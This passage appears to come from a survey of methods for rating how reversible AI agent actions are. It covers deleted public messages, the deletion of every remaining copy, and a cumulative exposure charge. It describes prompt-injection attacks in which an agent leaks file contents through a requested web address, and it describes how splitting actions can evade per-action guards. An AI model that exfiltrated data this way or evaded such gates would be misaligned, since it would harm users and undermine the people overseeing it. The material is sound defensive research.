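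In the retail tests, the program mostly refused to return or exchange delivered goods because it treats both as outside effects. But the shopping agent discussed earlier undoes a shipped order by returning the item. Compensating for an action often requires an outside effect, so a gate that blocks outside effects can also block compensation.

### A deleted message that people have already read

Suppose an agent posts a message in a public channel and then deletes it. The channel looks as it did before, but some people have read the message. The three systems rate the post differently. *Can You Undo It?* rates it R4, although a delete command exists, and POLAR's rules give it a score of 0. By analogy with the corrected email, *Revisable by Design* would call it compensable if a correction is good enough.

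The damage depends on whether anyone reads the message before the agent deletes it. If readers arrive at random, at an average rate of r per minute, the probability that nobody has read it after t minutes is e^(−rt):

| Time until deletion | Quiet channel, one reader per hour | Busy channel, one reader every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.997 | 0.37 |
| 1 minute | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 1 hour | 0.37 | practically 0 |

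The same tool call can therefore be almost perfectly restorable or practically irreversible. The gate has to rate it in advance, when nobody knows how soon someone will notice a mistake, so R4 is a sensible default. An operator can make posting safer, for example by holding outgoing messages for five minutes before anyone can see them, so that the agent can withdraw one without leaving a trace. A service that automatically forwards every post has the opposite effect, because deletion then comes too late even in a quiet channel.

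How reversible a message is also depends on its content. If it gave the wrong opening hours, a correction may fix everything people care about. If it contained a password, the owner can change it, which makes the leaked password useless unless somebody has already used it. If it revealed a medical diagnosis, there is no comparable fix.

*Can You Undo It?* treats a message intended for outsiders differently from a change that merely notifies them, and rates the latter by whether the change itself is recoverable. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar emails fifty guests, the move could still count as restorable, although some guests may already have rearranged their day. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between the two kinds of action needs clearer guidance.

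### Actions that are irreversible only together

If a file has two copies, the agent can undo the deletion of either one by duplicating the other, but it can't undo the deletion of both. A label for "delete" that assumes a backup exists will be wrong for the second deletion.

A rating that depended on the current state would catch this, because no copy would be left to restore from. More generally, an agent that can undo every step can undo the whole sequence by working backward. A sequence that cannot be undone must therefore contain at least one step that was not fully reversible when the agent took it.

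This argument assumes that each undo is certain to work and stays available. If each of a hundred undos has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 37%. If a shop allows free cancellation for ten minutes, an agent that has spent an hour placing orders can cancel only the most recent ones.

Leaks of private data are a more common example. Reading a file and fetching a web page are both rated R0. But an agent can put the file's contents into the web address it requests, which sends them to whoever runs the site. *Can You Undo It?* therefore includes a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises the rating to R4 for every call that could send data out, unless all of the call's destinations are on an approved list.

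The researchers applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained malicious instructions planted in the data. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. The 11 attacks that only the guard would have flagged all depend on treating web requests as possible leaks. The recordings can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

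*PASTABench* (2026) notes that existing guards typically judge each decision independently, which makes it hard to detect risks that build up over a series of actions that each look harmless.

Chen proposes charging the agent for its cumulative exposure, E, instead of for each action in isolation. An action that adds ΔE costs

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E),

where Φ is a function that rises with exposure. When these charges are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where E starts and ends. Take Φ(E) = E²/1000, with E in dollars. A single payment of $1,000 costs 1,000. Ten payments of $100 would cost only 10 each if the agent paid for them in isolation, or 100 in total. With cumulative charging they cost 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190, which again adds up to 1,000.

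The agent therefore gains nothing by splitting a large payment into small ones, as long as all of them count towards the same total. It could still gain by spreading them over several accounts or sessions, unless the rules combine those too. Chen acknowledges that the method also fails when the risk depends on the order of the actions. An agent that reads a secret file and then sends a message may put the file's contents in the message, which it cannot do if it sends the message first. If E counts only files read and messages sent, both orders produce the same exposure and the same total.
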